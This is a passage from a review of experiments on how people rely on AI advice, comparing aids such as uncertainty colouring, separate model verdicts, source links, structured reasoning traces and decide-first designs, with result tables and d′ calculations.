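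Advice that left its answer unstated did worst in the jar task. People followed 45% of the helpful advice and 45% of the unhelpful advice, so they did not distinguish between the two. Many apparently decided that the missing sum was not worth doing. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for the drop from 80% to 45%, which looks like a misprint for such a large change.) People who saw this advice also spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they took over their first estimate, as people who saw plain advice.

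Coloured words have a different weakness. They mark the model's uncertainty about wording, which isn't the same as uncertainty about facts. A model may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big", then assign a very high probability to a wrong date. The workers knew that red meant uncertain, but not how the software had measured uncertainty.

None of the aids made final answers significantly more accurate. Across all groups, workers got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either their own answer or the advice was right. On these questions, their confidence rose more after they made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

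### Splitting advice into its parts

If advice draws on several kinds of evidence, an interface can show what each kind suggests. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people in Germany and Austria. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car separately from its photographs, from specifications such as mileage, and from both together. Three car experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time.

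Everyone saw the combined assessment, presented as the AI's overall advice. Some groups also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

| Shown with the overall advice | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% | 0.23 |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.32 |
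| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

People who saw only the overall advice had a detection rate of 43.8% and a false alarm rate (the share of correct advice they overrode) of 32.2%, so their d′ was −0.156 − (−0.462), or 0.31. For people who saw everything, the rates were 35.4% and 22.6%, and d′ was −0.375 − (−0.752), or 0.38. The difference of 0.07 is about half its standard error, so discrimination hardly changed.

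Decisions still improved by five percentage points, because the AI was right three times out of four and people followed it more. With an AI that was right only half the time, the same rates would have produced 55.8% correct decisions without the extra information and 56.4% with it. People caught fewer of the AI's errors when they had the extra information, but an employer who measured only accuracy would have thought it helped staff catch more.

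The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed. In those cases, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation. But both verdicts came from the same model, so they were not independent, and the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed.

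When the verdicts disagreed, showing the conflict made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. Hiding agreement would remove the false reassurance. Explaining conflicts would help only if conflicts predict errors, which a company would have to establish for its own system. Where agreement reliably indicates that the advice is right, it would be sensible for users to follow the advice more often.

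### When checking costs less than doing the task

The explanations in the car experiment gave people more to read but did little to make the advice easier to check. If an AI system writes that a car's condition justifies its price, a buyer still has to appraise the car to know whether that is true.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a response to the effort and benefits involved, which designers can change, rather than a fixed flaw in human thinking. Someone with AI advice can do the task herself, check the advice, or simply accept it. Accepting it takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the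 task from scratch, and people should check more when a right answer is worth more to them.

Suppose a paralegal needs the notice period from a 60-page contract, and an AI tells her it is 30 days. If the AI links to clause 14, she can check the answer in a minute. A fluent explanation of why the period is 30 days saves her no time, because she still has to read the contract to check it.

The researchers tested the argument in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

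The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve by hand, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was laborious to follow, and people given the list overrelied about as much as those given no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in that version, but only 15 people saw it.

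*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which an AI's explanations made checking slower. Participants judged whether a tutor's short message to a student was effective praise. This took them about seven seconds without AI and about eleven when GPT-4 supplied a label and written reasons. The reasons made people more likely to accept the label, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve their accuracy.

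The maze is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers made sure every wrong explanation contained a visible fault. A language model can argue for a wrong answer in sentences that all look sound. The user can then check the answer quickly only if the model points to something outside its own argument, such as a clause, a record or a calculation that the user can repeat.

### Sources and contradictions

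Links to sources are the most common aid of this kind. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
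|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so people got better at telling the two apart and did not just become more or less cautious. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose from −0.33 to 0.15, an increase of about three times its standard error. Adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the agreement with wrong answers. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers had also benefited from seeing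 search results and quotations without the AI's verdict.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and across all the answers with sources, people clicked only 26% of the time. When Theta was wrong, even those who clicked usually stayed with the wrong answer. They answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5% when there were no links. Part of that gap may arise because people chose whether to click, and careful participants may have been more likely to do so.

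The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbot users cannot assume that theirs will be. Sources can also make a mistake more convincing. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians usually abandoned a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A contradiction is easy to check because all the evidence is already on the screen, but people still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained one, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, and the questions they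 appeared in may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. Unlike colouring that marks the model's uncertainty, these highlights would show the reader a specific conflict to resolve. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how often the highlights would lead people to reject a right answer because of a minor slip in its explanation.

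### Reasoning laid out for the reader

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers design these traces mainly to help the model reach the right answer, and the traces can be long and hard to follow. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies the argument about the effort of checking to reasoning traces and proposes testing whether readers can find the step where an error began.

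In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) redesigned the reasoning trace to make each step easy to check. The new format showed each step's goal, assumptions and result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. In an experiment, 80 people checked a model's solutions to four mathematical word problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. About half the participants saw the new format, and the rest saw an ordinary trace.

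People rated the new format as significantly easier to use and more useful, but they were no better at checking solutions with it. They classified 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people given ordinary traces, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirteen of the 37 people with the new format recognized at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces.

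The length of the traces is a likely reason. Repeating the context in every step made them about three times as long, so the whole solution may have taken more work to check even though each step was easier. School-level word problems are also quick to solve by hand, so by Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument the format could save little effort. It might work better on problems that take an hour to solve.

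### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also withhold the advice until the user has committed to an answer. Researchers call this and similar designs cognitive forcing, because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. Other cognitive forcing designs make the user wait for the advice or request it.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several earlier experiments with decide-first designs, in which people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. In one by Green and Chen, people and AI together performed better when people decided first. In another, by Fogliato and colleagues, people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues found that three forcing designs, one of them decide-first, reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations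 did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that Buçinca's designs also made people follow correct advice less often, so at least part of the effect was general caution.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs helped least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing designs made automation bias worse.

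Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered before seeing any advice. Even so, on the logic questions, people who then saw plain advice followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answer.

Spillner and colleagues' own data show a further limit. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI prediction that was right 73% of the time, and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as if they had simply copied the AI. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they spent 46% less time on the second decision and changed their minds in fewer than 1% of cases.

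Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice therefore offers little protection when both make the same mistake, and the agreement makes the person more comfortable with the wrong answer. If the participants' errors had been independent of the AI's, about a third of the AI's errors would have matched a participant's wrong choice. The true share would be higher if both found the same students hard to predict.

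The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the option the AI had not recommended. Of the participants who received this test, 87% missed the instruction. All of them had already agreed with the AI on that case, which was the easiest in the set, so they had little reason to read on. The result is weaker evidence of how closely people read when the AI contradicts them.

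Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. A radiologist can form a first impression of an X-ray fairly quickly, but a claims handler who must judge a file before opening the AI's summary does most of the work the summary was supposed to save. An employer could require a first decision only for a random sample of files, or for those where a mistake would be expensive.

Users' dislike of these aids may be harder to avoid. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Workers in Bo and colleagues' study rated advice as less helpful with any of the three aids than without one, and coloured words also lowered their ratings of its accuracy. Staff who resent a decide-first screen can type any answer to get past it, and the employer would then have a record of independent judgements that staff hadn't made.

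### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

Sources and decide-first designs both work better for someone who can recognize a wrong answer, so employers might ask whether to look for checkers who know the subject or checkers who know about AI. Chen and colleagues' experiment on praise partly tests this by comparing 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants. All first read a short guide to effective praise. GPT-4's labels were right 80% of the time, and the table shows the results when people saw the labels without reasons.

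| Measure | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on cases the AI got wrong, without seeing its label | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Followed a wrong label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Rejected a right label | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| d′ | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All decisions correct | 70.3% | 74.2% |

Wrong labels raised tutors' error rate on those cases by about 14 percentage points, compared with 22 for lay participants. But tutors also rejected more right labels, and their d′ was almost identical to lay participants'. They were warier of the AI but no better at telling its right labels from its wrong ones. Because most of the labels were right, this wariness did not improve their overall accuracy.

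The experiment is a weak test of subject knowledge, because the tutors were no better at the task than the lay participants when neither group had AI. The tutors judged 69.6% of the messages correctly and the lay participants 71.4%. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, and Chen and colleagues did not measure what either group knew about AI.

Expertise seems to protect people more when it makes them better at the task, as it did for the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice. But that analysis covered only the wrong advice, so these people may have been warier of advice in general, as the tutors were.

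There is less evidence that familiarity with AI helps. Bo and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often thought more highly of the advice but did not rely on it any differently. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, neither experience with AI nor knowledge of student careers detectably changed how long people considered the AI's suggestion. People can use AI often without understanding where it fails, so these results do not rule out a benefit from specific lessons.

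Experts tend to discount good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the session went on, apparently because weighing each recommendation against their own view was tiring. When the AI gave no advice on some decisions, they accepted more of the advice they did get, while people who rated their own knowledge as low tended to accept less. An interface that suits a firm's specialists may therefore not suit its trainees.

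For a more direct comparison, researchers could randomly assign inexperienced car buyers to an hour's lesson on either used-car prices or how language models fail. Both groups would then judge cars with the same mix of right and wrong advice, and the researchers would compare their detection and false alarm rates.
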